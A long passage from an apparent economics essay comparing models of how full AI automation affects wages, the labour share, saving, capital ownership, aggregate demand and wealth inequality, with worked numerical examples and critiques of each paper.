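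Growth doesn't explode in this version because compute grows at a rate fixed outside the model. In the previous section, higher output paid for more machines, which raised output further. Korinek and Suh keep this feedback when they add automated research, and beyond a certain level of automation both output and wages become infinite in finite time. Both models therefore allow an economy in which workers grow rich from wages alone while their share of income falls toward zero.

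### Whether workers lose in absolute terms

Restrepo concludes that workers' total earnings are at least as high after AGI as before. He imagines a small, representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing as people did before. With constant returns, their output there would equal their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose the output they had been adding, which equals their new wages. Production in a competitive economy is already efficient, so the move can't raise total output, and the new wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

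This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two papers compare full automation with different economies. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, and his model contains no other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is A both when machines can do nothing and after full automation. Workers lose only relative to the stage in between, when plentiful capital does many tasks and people are scarce in the rest. According to Korinek and Suh, that stage is the world of the past 200 years, so their comparison is the relevant one for someone working today.

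Restrepo's model produces a similar fall in individual workers' wages. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful and each advance in algorithms immediately automates another task, wages can jump up or down. Once machines can do the last task that only people with a certain skill could do, the premium for that skill disappears and those workers' wage drops to the cost of replacing them with compute, despite the guarantee for workers as a group.

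The guarantee would hold for real workers only if they could take tools, buildings and land with them into the imagined zone, but the owners might earn more from these in the AGI economy.

### Robots or better equipment

In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell argues that theory alone doesn't determine the effect of full automation on wages. In almost every model, output rises greatly and the labour share falls greatly. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so it can rise or fall.

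One of his examples divides capital into robots, which replace workers, and equipment, which makes people and robots more productive. Suppose equipment always earns a third of income and workers, human or robot, earn the rest. Owners divide their capital so that both uses bring the same return, which leaves each worker with equipment worth half as much as a robot. If a robot takes 200 units of capital, each worker has 100 units of equipment.

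Full automation ends with robots as perfect substitutes for workers, but its effect on wages depends on how much equipment each person had before. If each person had 50 units, robots aren't worth building at first. Owners add equipment until each person has 100 units, which raises wages by 26%, and then build robots without lowering wages. If each person already had 200 units, owners convert some equipment into robots, and wages fall by 21%.

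Trammell uses this example to reject a calculation by Korinek and Suh of where wages would settle. As he describes it, they fit a CES function to today's economy and then make capital and labour perfect substitutes while keeping the weight on capital fixed. He sees no justification for keeping it fixed, and other choices can produce very different wages. Their task model also depends on such a choice. It assumes that one unit of capital replaces one worker, so the final wage equals the return on one unit. If replacing a worker took three units, the wage would be three times that return. The 64% fall is therefore better read as an illustration than an estimate.

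Wages can even fall towards zero when capital and labour are not perfect substitutes. Suppose one sector uses only machines and another uses both people and equipment:

Y = A·(machines) + √(equipment × B·L)

Here A is the productivity of capital in the first sector and B is the productivity of labour. Owners move capital between the sectors until the return is the same in both. With plenty of capital, the wage is B/(4A). If capital in the first sector becomes twice as productive, owners withdraw three quarters of the capital from the second sector and the wage halves. The wage rises only if B grows faster than A. Trammell thinks economists often overlook this possibility, because in the simplest models more capital never lowers wages.

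He thinks non-economists often make a different mistake when they ask why anyone would hire a person if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, its price will rise. Cheap robots in one occupation lower wages there because that occupation's output becomes abundant relative to everything else. If all production expands together, relative abundance doesn't change, and wages need not fall unless something else runs short.

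### Land and other scarce factors

Land, minerals and sunlight could run short, because nobody can produce more of them. Trammell's simplest case has perfect substitution with decreasing returns:

Y = √(AK + BL)

With one worker and BL equal to 1, raising AK from 3 to 99 increases output from 2 to 10 but lowers the wage from 0.25 to 0.05. The wage falls because each additional robot leaves the worker and the other robots with fewer resources to work with. If the missing factor is land, landowners receive the half of output that doesn't go to labour or capital, so their income rises from 1 to 5.

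In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever. When they add a scarce factor that always earns 10% of income, wages instead peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. The factor's scarcity lowers the return on each additional machine, so owners eventually stop adding to their capital. Automation continues and overtakes capital accumulation, however thick the tail of complex tasks. The wage ends at the return that just compensates owners for wear on their machines and for delaying consumption. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, this is 0.14, compared with 0.5 after a collapse without the scarce factor.

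Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails if land or other resources limit output, since the zone without AGI would have to compete for them. He expects the effect to be limited, partly because AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and land. He adds that wages and resource income together would still rise, so people would not be collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example with the square root, the combined income rises from 1.25 to 5.05, but a worker without land is left with 0.05. Unlike his argument about wages, this one protects only people who own some of the land.

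It is uncertain how soon scarcity would matter. Trammell notes that natural resources currently earn a relatively small share of output, and he considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's. The approximation might not hold for an economy that has grown a thousandfold.

### A falling labour share with rising wages

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share has been good for wages and probably still would be, because the automation behind it also raises output. They prove that, for a given technology with competition and constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. Wages rise as the labour share falls towards that level, and fall if it drops further.

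They estimate from data on twelve rich countries, including the United States, that the labour share is above this level in all of them. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) would raise wages by 2.4%. They attribute 15.7% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in the share.

These numbers should be treated with caution because the formula behind them includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the unit of measurement. In the simplest case, with an elasticity of substitution of one, a labour share of 60% and capital of $250 per hour worked, the formula implies that a 1% fall in the share raises wages by 2.3%. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, as 0.25, the formula implies that wages fall by 1.8%. The results differ because the calculation holds overall productivity constant while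 the labour share changes, and the meaning of constant productivity depends on the unit. The theorem doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show whether a country's labour share is above or below the best share.

Partial automation could plausibly raise wages while lowering the labour share. Both happened in the CES example with an elasticity of 2, and *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a range of elasticities above one in which AI has both effects.

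The result does not extend to full automation. With a fixed amount of capital per worker, Autor and Kausik's formula gives a wage of zero when the labour share is zero. But on the way to full automation, capital per worker grows without limit while the labour share shrinks. Their theorem compares different shares at one level of capital, so it can't determine what happens to the wage, which is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, when the share falls towards zero as output soars. In the models above, the wage can grow forever, settle at a constant or fall towards zero. Autor and Kausik also exclude the case in which the labour share falls because firms gain market power, which would lower wages directly.

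Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show how the labour share might fall sharply before full automation. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but robotics does not advance rapidly. Output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher.

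If labour's share of output would otherwise have stayed at 60%, total labour income is 1.32 × 45/60, or 99% of what it would have been. Practically all of the additional output goes to the owners of capital, even though many workers earn much more. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario, and they expect the division to change once there has been time to build more capital. In standard models, the return on capital then goes back to its usual level and workers receive the whole gain. This result depends on production still needing people, so it does not hold under full automation.

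### Who receives the capital income

All these models derive the incomes of labour and capital from assumptions about technology and competition. Korinek and Suh assume that one representative household receives both incomes. In their baseline AGI scenario, the household's wage falls by 64%, but its consumption eventually grows by 18% a year because it owns all the machines. A person who owned no machines would face the same fall in wages and receive none of that growth.

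Restrepo doesn't specify who owns the compute. In the 999-to-1 example, someone with an average wage and an equal claim to the compute would have an income 1,000 times that wage, while someone with no claim would have only the wage. Ownership can't affect growth in his model, because compute grows at an assumed rate regardless of who receives the income from it.

Trammell expects most people's income after full automation to come from investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high. He thinks redistribution might increase, because governments now limit it partly for fear that high taxes discourage productive people from working, and taxes would not discourage robots. This political forecast assumes that the people who want redistribution can still obtain it.

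None of the models includes the possibility that owners lose control of their capital. Korinek and Suh's household chooses how much to save, and their firms maximise profit. Restrepo assumes that compute goes wherever it adds most to output. He suggests that governments could pay a universal income or treat compute as a public resource and distribute the returns. People could receive the same payments from public compute whether voters, officials or an AI system decided how to use the compute.

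## Models in which ownership affects growth: saving, finance and demand

If everyone saves the same fraction of their income, an economy in which machines build machines grows at the same rate no matter who owns the machines. But households save different fractions, and they may save a different share of wages than of capital income. Several models include these differences, and in some of them automation reduces the saving that finances it.

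### Saving only out of wages

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, use a life-cycle model in which each person lives for two periods. The young have only their unskilled labour. They consume half of their wage and save the other half, partly as machines and partly as skills for later use. The old consume everything their machines and skills earn and leave no inheritance. All the machines and skills in one period are therefore funded by the previous period's wages.

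In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, machines do the same work as unskilled workers, while skilled workers complement both. In their numerical example, a machine does the work of one young worker until an unexpected improvement lets it do the work of ten. Young workers' wages halve, so they save half as much. The next generation then starts work in an economy with fewer machines and fewer skills, and earns even less.

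| Generation | Wage when young | Saving | Consumption when old | Lifetime wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 5.10 | 2.55 | 13.0 | 5.76 |
| Old when machines improve | 5.10 | 2.55 | 49.4 | 11.22 |
| Young when machines improve | 2.53 | 1.27 | 25.7 | 5.70 |
| All later generations | 2.03 | 1.02 | 20.6 | 4.58 |

The wage and wellbeing columns come from the paper, and the other two are calculated from its numbers. Only the generation that already owns machines and skills when the improvement arrives gains from it.

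The "misery" in the title is a fall in later generations' wellbeing, which happens even though output and lifetime consumption both end up higher than before. Output jumps from 18.1 to 51.9, then falls to 22.7 as saving shrinks, which is still 25% above where it started. Later generations consume 21.6 over their lives, compared with 15.6 before, but almost all of it comes in old age. Wellbeing in the example is the square root of consumption in youth times consumption in old age, so having very little in youth greatly reduces wellbeing.

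The wage falls only in versions of the model where machines replace unskilled workers easily enough compared with how easily anything replaces skilled ones. If skilled labour earns 40% of income and has an elasticity of substitution of one with everything else, the wage falls only if the elasticity between machines and unskilled workers exceeds 2.5.

Sachs and Kotlikoff also model a case in which the government takes 0.25 of the 1.13 units of machinery from the old when the improvement arrives. It keeps that amount invested and pays the rest of the income to the young, who can then save more. As a result, the economy ends up with nearly four times as much capital as it would have had without the transfer. Every generation is better off than before the improvement, including the one that lost some of its machines. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference in output comes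 entirely from who receives the machines' income.

This economy stops growing in the long run whoever owns the machines, so the example shows an effect on the level of output. In an AK economy, the same saving behaviour can eliminate growth. Only the young save, and the capital stock in each period is half of the previous period's wages. Because total wages are constant, capital doesn't grow, however productive the machines are. For ownership not to affect growth, people must therefore save the same fraction of wages as of capital income, and the same fraction as one another.

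Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that automation is more likely to reduce wellbeing when saving is low. They also find that a large improvement in machines can raise long-run welfare where a small one lowers it.

### When old software competes with programmers

In *Robots Are Us*, a model by Benzell and colleagues, output can fall below its starting level. Imas explains how in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Programmers write code, which combines with capital to make goods, while other workers provide services that machines can't. If software starts to last longer, programmers at first earn more, because their work keeps its value, and they save more. But old code accumulates, and firms need less new code. For example, a company with a chess program that beats every human has little reason to pay anyone to improve it. Programmers move into services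 and push wages down there too. Saving then falls, and the capital stock shrinks.

Imas reports two simulations. In the first, the young save 20% and the durability of code rises from 0 to 0.7, on a scale where zero means no code lasts into the next period. National income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. The capital stock ends 65% lower, wages 25% lower and long-run welfare 16.5% lower. In the second, the young save 85%, and the same increase in durability raises welfare permanently.

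Neither saving rate is an estimate for a real economy, and each period lasts 30 to 40 years, which leaves time for policy and behaviour to change. The decline also depends on people having finite lives. As Imas notes, people who lived forever would respond to a shortage of capital by saving more, because scarce capital earns a high return. But the young in this model can save only out of their wages, however high the return.

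### Bond and Kremens's threshold for capital dominance

Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, assume that people live forever and divide them into capitalists and workers, who differ only in how well they invest. If capital earns 11% before costs, for example, capitalists might lose 4.3 percentage points to wear and other holding costs, while workers lose 7.3. Bond and Kremens call this gap a financial friction, which covers anything from high fees to poor investment choices. Greater impatience among workers would have the same mathematical effect. They cite an estimate that the richest 0.01% of Americans earn nearly three percentage points more on fixed-income investments than the bottom 99.9%.

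Each year, machines become able to do a fraction θ of the tasks that only people could do before. The economy approaches full automation without ever reaching it. Tasks are gross complements, as in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and saving. Bond and Kremens ask when automation wins that race and all national income flows to the owners of capital, an outcome they call capital dominance. It is certain to occur when

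θ > (1 − σ)(A − δ − ρ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, A is what a unit of capital produces in a year once machines do everything, δ is the capitalists' yearly cost of holding capital, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The second bracket is the reward for saving, after costs and impatience. A higher reward raises the threshold because capital accumulates faster, which keeps labour scarce. Stronger complementarity (a lower σ) also raises it.

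Using American data up to 2019, Bond and Kremens put A at 11.1% or more, δ at 4.3% and ρ at 2%. If σ is 0.5, θ has to exceed about 2.4% a year. They estimate its current value at about 0.9%, based on a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will disrupt roughly 5% of GDP over ten years. Automation at that pace would leave workers with a stable share of income, but the share could be low: the calibration gives lower bounds of 8.5% to 18%, compared with a share of about 60% today.

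The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on that forecast. By the same formula, θ reaches 2.4% if machines take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks each decade. In the first decade, those tasks would be worth about 13% of GDP. Automation is far faster in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. But a short burst wouldn't be enough, because the condition concerns the long-run rate of automation.

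Below the threshold, faster automation benefits both workers and capitalists, and their consumption grows at the same rate. Above it, workers' consumption still grows, but more slowly than capitalists', and workers have more and more leisure. If automation is fast enough, workers start to hold capital and eventually live almost entirely on the income from it.

Output growth above the threshold is

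η(A − δ − ρ)

where η measures how easily people trade consumption for leisure. If η is 0.5, the economy grows by 2.4% a year when capitalists hold the capital, but by only 0.9% in a population made up entirely of people with the workers' higher costs. The investing ability of whoever holds the capital thus affects growth permanently. The initial distribution doesn't, because nearly all the capital ends up with the capitalists in any case.

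Financial frictions can also make capital dominance possible at a lower rate of automation. Workers who can't invest well may stay poor and work long hours. If human and automated tasks are strong complements, the extra labour lowers wages so much that total labour income falls, which keeps workers poor. The same rate of automation can then lead to either capital dominance or a stable labour share. With a three-point gap in investment costs, σ at 0.5 and η at only 0.1, capital dominance becomes possible at an automation rate of 1.2% a year instead of 2.4%. Even the lower rate is above the estimated current one.

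### A basic income compared with slower automation

Suppose the economy is above the threshold and a government wants workers' consumption to equal a fixed fraction x of national income. Bond and Kremens compare a tax on capital that pays for a basic income with a policy of slowing automation until wages provide the same fraction. Workers' consumption then grows in the long run at these rates:

with the tax: η(A(1 − x) − δ − ρ)

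with slower automation: η(A(1 − x)^(1/(1 − σ)) − δ − ρ)

The exponent in the second formula is greater than one, so slower automation always reduces growth more than the tax does. With the American values, σ and η at 0.5, and a target of 20%, growth is 2.4% a year with neither policy, 1.3% with the tax and 0.4% with slower automation.

Slowing automation and taxing capital owners both reduce growth by lowering the return owners get for saving. Slowing automation lowers the return by making capital more abundant relative to output. Owners earn less on each machine but have more machines per unit of output, so their share of income falls by less than the return. A tax takes income from owners directly, so it achieves the same share for workers while reducing growth less.

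The comparison assumes that the government can keep collecting the tax when capitalists receive all pre-tax income. It also places no value on having a job. But it shows that redistribution can change growth permanently when owners respond to returns.

### Automation that pays for itself

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's economy, investment comes entirely from wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when automation no longer needs this source of finance. They distinguish physical capital from artificial labour, meaning AI and robots that do work like people but that investors can own and multiply like machines. Automation breakaway occurs when

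s_K·Y_K + s_Λ·Y_Λ ≥ T

Y_K and Y_Λ are the incomes from physical capital and artificial labour, and s_K and s_Λ are the fractions of those incomes that are saved. T is the investment needed to maintain the whole system and automate further tasks at a given pace. In words, saving from these two incomes covers the required investment, so automation could continue even if workers saved nothing.

The equal-saving AK economy that grows by 15% a year starts past this point, because saving from capital income alone is four times what is needed to replace worn-out machines. Sachs and Kotlikoff's economy can never reach it, because the old save none of their capital income.

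Breakaway, the point at which AI and capital begin to finance themselves, can happen while people still do essential work, and an almost fully automated economy may still need savings from wages. Breakaway also doesn't have to make workers poorer. Additional artificial labour always increases saving from non-labour income, but it reduces total wages only if it replaces people easily enough. When physical capital earns a third of income, total wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour exceeds three.

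Breakaway can become stronger even while output falls. The table applies Edhan and Hellman's production function to AI systems that are less productive than the people they replace. The AI systems' share of tasks rises from 50% to 60%. Physical capital earns a third of income, the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is two, and the investment figures are illustrative.

| | AI does 50% of tasks | AI does 60% of tasks |
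|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 97.0 |
| Wages | 37.0 | 29.4 |
| Income of capital and AI | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Saving from that income, at 40% | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| Investment needed | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| Surplus | −0.8 | 0.6 |

Output falls by 3%, but enough income moves from workers to the owners of capital and AI that the owners' saving covers the investment. Breakaway measures only whether automation could continue without workers' savings, not whether the economy has more to invest. If workers also saved 40% of their income, total saving would fall with output, from 40 to 38.8.

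Firms that maximise profit would normally avoid automation that makes production less efficient. Edhan and Hellman take the required pace of automation as given and don't explain why firms would keep to it when it lowers efficiency. Their result therefore shows what is possible within the accounting and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

An economy that has passed the breakaway point falls back below it if saving from non-labour income doesn't keep up with the cost of automating the remaining tasks. In the paper's simplest version, this cost is inversely proportional to the fraction of tasks left to people, so at a constant pace of automation it grows without limit as full automation approaches. The cost stays manageable only if the required pace slows.

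Edhan and Hellman then let investors choose how much to rely on workers' savings. This outside finance has extra costs, such as fees and contracts, and investors expect wages to shrink. Investors may therefore start to rely less on workers' savings while these savings are still worth more than they cost.

The condition classifies saving by the source of the income, not by who saves it. A nurse's reinvested dividends count toward the left-hand side of the inequality just as a billionaire's do. Automation could therefore become independent of wages even if ordinary households owned all the capital and AI.

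### Who receives the income from AI

According to Edhan and Hellman, Lagarda and colleagues (2026) study how the ownership of AI capital affects household income, saving and capital formation. Edhan and Hellman also cite a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero in which a shift of income from labour to capital can sustain a permanently higher capital stock, because capital income goes to wealthier people, who save more. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, the capital stock declines instead because capital income goes to retired people, who save nothing.

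Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, makes ownership a separate variable. Firms that automate earn extra profits. A fraction of these goes to domestic households in proportion to their wealth, and the rest goes to claimants outside the household sector, such as foreign owners. The larger the households' fraction, the higher the return on their saving. Compared with an economy that doesn't automate, automation lowers long-run consumption and capital in an adverse scenario and raises both in a favourable one.

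The scenarios can't show how much of the difference comes from ownership, because they also differ in productivity, how quickly existing capital becomes obsolete and how exposed workers are. Bayraktar describes the adverse scenario as a stress test, not a central estimate. A rough comparison with American data places the present economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

### Can an economy run out of customers?

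The demand-collapse argument concerns the danger of too much saving, rather than the danger of too little discussed so far. Imas illustrates it with an example he credits to Tom Cunningham. On an island, a hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts with nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. The workers spend all their wages. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

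When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers move to the coconut groves. Fish become cheap, and the workers may be better off. Then automatic harvesters replace them there too. With no other work and no income, they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the ten owners want only 200 between them and the workers can't pay for the rest, so output falls.

In Imas's formal version, firms produce only what people buy:

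output = baseline consumption / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is the part of spending that doesn't depend on income, and the marginal propensity to consume is the fraction of an additional dollar that someone spends. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of an additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, the average marginal propensity is 0.62, and baseline consumption of 38 gives output of 100. Automation then cuts the labour share to 5%, which lowers the average to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but baseline consumption rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 52.

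The fall in output depends largely on the satiation assumption. If lower prices raised baseline consumption to just over 80 instead of 40, output wouldn't fall even with a labour share of zero. Imas points out that people have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and that AI may create more of them.

The example also assumes that unspent income disappears. Normally owners would lend or invest it, and interest rates would fall until someone used it. Imas therefore adds investment and a floor on interest rates. After wages collapse, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep output at 100. He considers this unrealistic unless many more projects become profitable, and output in this version falls to about 37.

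In the models of explosive growth, however, machines that can build more machines offer such projects. The demand-collapse argument therefore holds only if owners have a reason not to want more machines. They would have one if they already had everything they wanted, but owners who wanted to build a city, fund research or be richer than one another would still invest.

Another weakness of the island example is that competing owners should rent out any idle nets and ladders for almost nothing, so the workers could fish and pick coconuts for one another. This is close to Restrepo's imagined zone without AGI. Workers end up with nothing only if they lose access to the tools, the sea or the groves, which is a problem of ownership more than of demand.

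Imas himself thinks that AI probably won't make the economy shrink. For that to happen, labour's share of income would have to fall a long way, and he expects a gradual transition in which people keep some kinds of work. He also thinks that savings could finance new products and markets, and that governments would probably respond before growth turned negative. But he expects weak demand to slow growth, and stresses that people who lose their wages can suffer greatly even while GDP rises.

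More income should go to people who save if an economy is shrinking because its capital is running down, and to people who spend if it is shrinking because demand is collapsing. Imas suggests that broad ownership of capital could help with both problems.

### Temporary and lasting effects

How long the distribution of capital matters depends on whether wealth can move towards people who save. In a fully automated version of the hundred-person economy, each machine produces output equal to its own value every year, and 5% of machines wear out. One person saves 40% of income and the other ninety-nine save 5%, so the saver's holdings grow by 35% a year while everyone else's stay constant. If the saver owns all the machines at the start, the economy grows by 35% a year from the beginning. If everyone starts with an equal share, it grows by only 0.35% in the first year, but the saver owns half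 of the machines after about 15 years and growth approaches 35%. Output remains about 15 years behind the level it would have reached if the saver had owned all the machines at the start.

The starting distribution therefore affects the growth rate only temporarily in this model, provided the saver owns some machines at the start. If the saver starts with none and nobody earns wages, the economy never grows.

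The same reasoning limits the conclusions we can draw from Sachs and Kotlikoff's saving pattern in an AK economy, where growth stops only because every owner of capital consumes all the income from it. If a single family or endowment reinvested 20%, its capital would grow by 15% a year and it would eventually own most of the capital in the economy. Output would then grow, but the young would still earn low wages and own almost none of the machines.

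The effects in Bond and Kremens's model last longer, because a tax or a poor investment technology keeps lowering the return to the people who save. But neither can start or stop explosive growth in the model, because it holds technology constant apart from a steady rate of automation, and growth always settles at a constant rate.

Explosive growth depends less on ownership than one might infer from these models. If machines improve by 2% a year and their owners reinvest a constant fraction of the income, growth accelerates whether that fraction is 20% or 10%. Halving the fraction delays the acceleration by about 35 years, the time machines take to become twice as productive. Growth does not accelerate if owners reinvest nothing, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff, or if they reduce the fraction they reinvest as fast as the machines improve.

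## Inequality among human owners: Trammell and Patel's Capital in the 22nd Century

The previous models took the distribution of capital as given and worked out its effect on growth, but growth after full automation can also change that distribution. In the December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Patel argue that unless governments redistribute on a large scale, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. Their argument is about shares of wealth and income, and in a note added in January 2026 they accept that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

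### Piketty's thesis and its critics

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute or a shock such as a war destroys large fortunes. Rich people save a larger fraction of their income and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's.

The usual objection is that this process corrects itself. Someone with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. As in the CES example, capital owners' share of income then shrinks if the elasticity of substitution is below one. Piketty's argument requires an elasticity above one, which he believed had been the case for centuries.

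Trammell and Patel agree with Piketty's critics about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which would make little sense if machines could easily replace workers.

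Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was scarce relative to output and its share of income was low. If the elasticity were below one, the share should have been high. Trammell and Patel respond by citing a 2014 paper by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and accounted properly for depreciation and prices.

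They expect advanced AI and robots to raise the elasticity well above one, which would let Piketty's mechanism work as he described.

### What follows from automation alone

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give the US coefficient as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first gave 0.83 for wealth but corrected it after the report behind that number went offline. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

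If everyone holds the same mix of assets, and so earns the same return, each person's share of income will equal their share of wealth once wages are a negligible part of income. The Gini coefficient for income then rises from 0.42 to about 0.75. This result requires no assumption about who saves more or invests better, but it does assume that today's distribution of wealth lasts until wages become negligible. Saving from wages could change that distribution first. In the earlier example of an owner with 40 machines and 99 workers who saved part of their wages, the workers ended up with two thirds of the capital.

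But people hold different mixes of assets. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation because it doesn't help to produce computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't want it. The land under it is rarely scarce either. The price of a median American house, about $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Much of a city home's value comes from being near other people, and they expect that nearness to matter less too. They make an exception for places such as the world's most beautiful beach, because rich people may compete for them.

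Shares in companies should gain much more, and far fewer people own them. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the public stock held by American households, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. If every household within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. This is a minimum, because any inequality within the groups would raise the coefficient, though Trammell and Patel hesitate to call it one.

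Full automation could therefore push income inequality above 0.75 if income came mainly from companies. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an illustration. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

### Why the gap might keep widening

Inequality would stay at that level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel forecast ever-growing inequality by keeping the assumptions about taxes and shocks but letting saving rates and returns differ between people. Their forecast therefore depends on how much people save and which investments they can make, as well as on automation.

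Small differences in saving matter a great deal when returns are high. At a return of 30%, someone who saves 50% of their income has wealth that grows at 15% a year. Someone who saves 40% has wealth that grows at 12%. With continuous compounding, the ratio between their fortunes grows at 3% a year. It doubles about every 23 years and reaches twenty after a century. (With yearly compounding, it doubles every 26 years and reaches fourteen.)

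The table applies this to a hundred people who start with equal wealth. One saves 50% and the others save 40%.

| Years | Wealth of the high saver relative to each other person | High saver's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 23 | 2 | 2% |
| 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 200 | 403 | 80% |
| 300 | 8,103 | 99% |

The others still grow richer in absolute terms, and after a century each is about 160,000 times as rich as at the start. For the first six years, they consume more than the high saver because they spend a larger share of their income.

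At a return of 5%, the same saving rates would give growth of 2.5% and 2%, and the gap would take 139 years to double. Full automation therefore speeds up the divergence by raising returns, and it also stops wages from narrowing the gap. Unequal returns have a similar effect to unequal saving. If both people save half of their income but one earns a 36% return and the other 30%, their wealth grows at 18% and 15%, again a difference of three points.

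The high saver's lead also depends on avoiding large losses. By the same arithmetic, the family would lose its entire lead if war, confiscation or a careless heir wiped out 95% of its fortune once a century.

Willingness to take risks also affects who ends up owning the wealth. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple the stake or to lose it all. Someone who stakes everything each time has less than one chance in a thousand of having anything left after ten rounds. Someone who always stakes half their wealth can expect no long-run growth, because a win doubles their wealth and a loss halves it. The Kelly rule is to stake the share that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Here that share is a quarter, and wealth then grows by about 6% per round in the long run. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who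 invest roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. Greater patience and a larger starting fortune make a person more likely to be among the eventual owners.

### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel move too quickly from easy substitution of capital for labor to an economy in which capital receives all income. Capital's share might rise to 70% or 80% and stay there. For the share to approach 100%, capital has to grow without limit, and people will keep investing only if the return always covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting.

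In the CES example with an elasticity of 2, another machine adds at least 0.25 to yearly output, however many there already are. If a machine costs 1, depreciation is 7% and savers want a 3% return, a machine has to earn 0.10 a year. Every machine earns more than that, so capital grows forever and the labour share goes to zero. If depreciation is 30%, which Albrecht considers plausible for advanced AI hardware, a machine has to earn 0.33. People then stop adding capital at about 10 machines per worker, when capital receives 76% of income. At that share, if everyone earned the same wage, a wealth Gini of 0.75 would give an income Gini of 0.57.

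Most of this depreciation is obsolescence, though, which weakens Albrecht's argument. Suppose 5% comes from physical wear and 25% from the arrival of better or cheaper machines. If a machine costs 1 today, an equally good one will cost 0.75 in a year. The rental formula in Albrecht's notes makes the amount a machine must earn proportional to its price, so that amount falls from 0.33 to about 0.25. It keeps falling as long as progress continues, which removes the limit on accumulation. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too, and a machine only has to earn enough to cover wear and the return investors require for waiting. High obsolescence can slow accumulation for a time, but it seems unlikely to stop it permanently.

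In the standard model, the labour share does not fall to zero without growth, even if capital and labour are perfect substitutes. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, the two were perfect substitutes and total wages stayed at 60. The labour share fell only because capital grew. This contradicts Albrecht's further claim that perfect substitution makes labour worthless regardless of how much capital exists.

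His other, stronger objection is that returns would eventually diminish if land, energy or some other input ran short. Trammell and Patel accept this for the very long run and expect nearly all income to go to the owners of natural resources by then. They doubt it will matter soon, since those owners now receive about 5% of income. If a shortage did occur, saving would have mattered mainly because the people who had saved the most could buy the resources first.

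Albrecht also disagrees with Trammell and Patel about whether a tax on capital could help workers, a policy question separate from the forecast.

### Private markets after the AI listings

Trammell and Patel give two reasons why the rich earn higher returns. First, large investors can spread the cost of good advice over more money. Piketty found that America's largest university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Second, companies often grow fastest while they are still private and ordinary savers can't buy their shares. In December 2025, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but someone with an American workplace pension could not.

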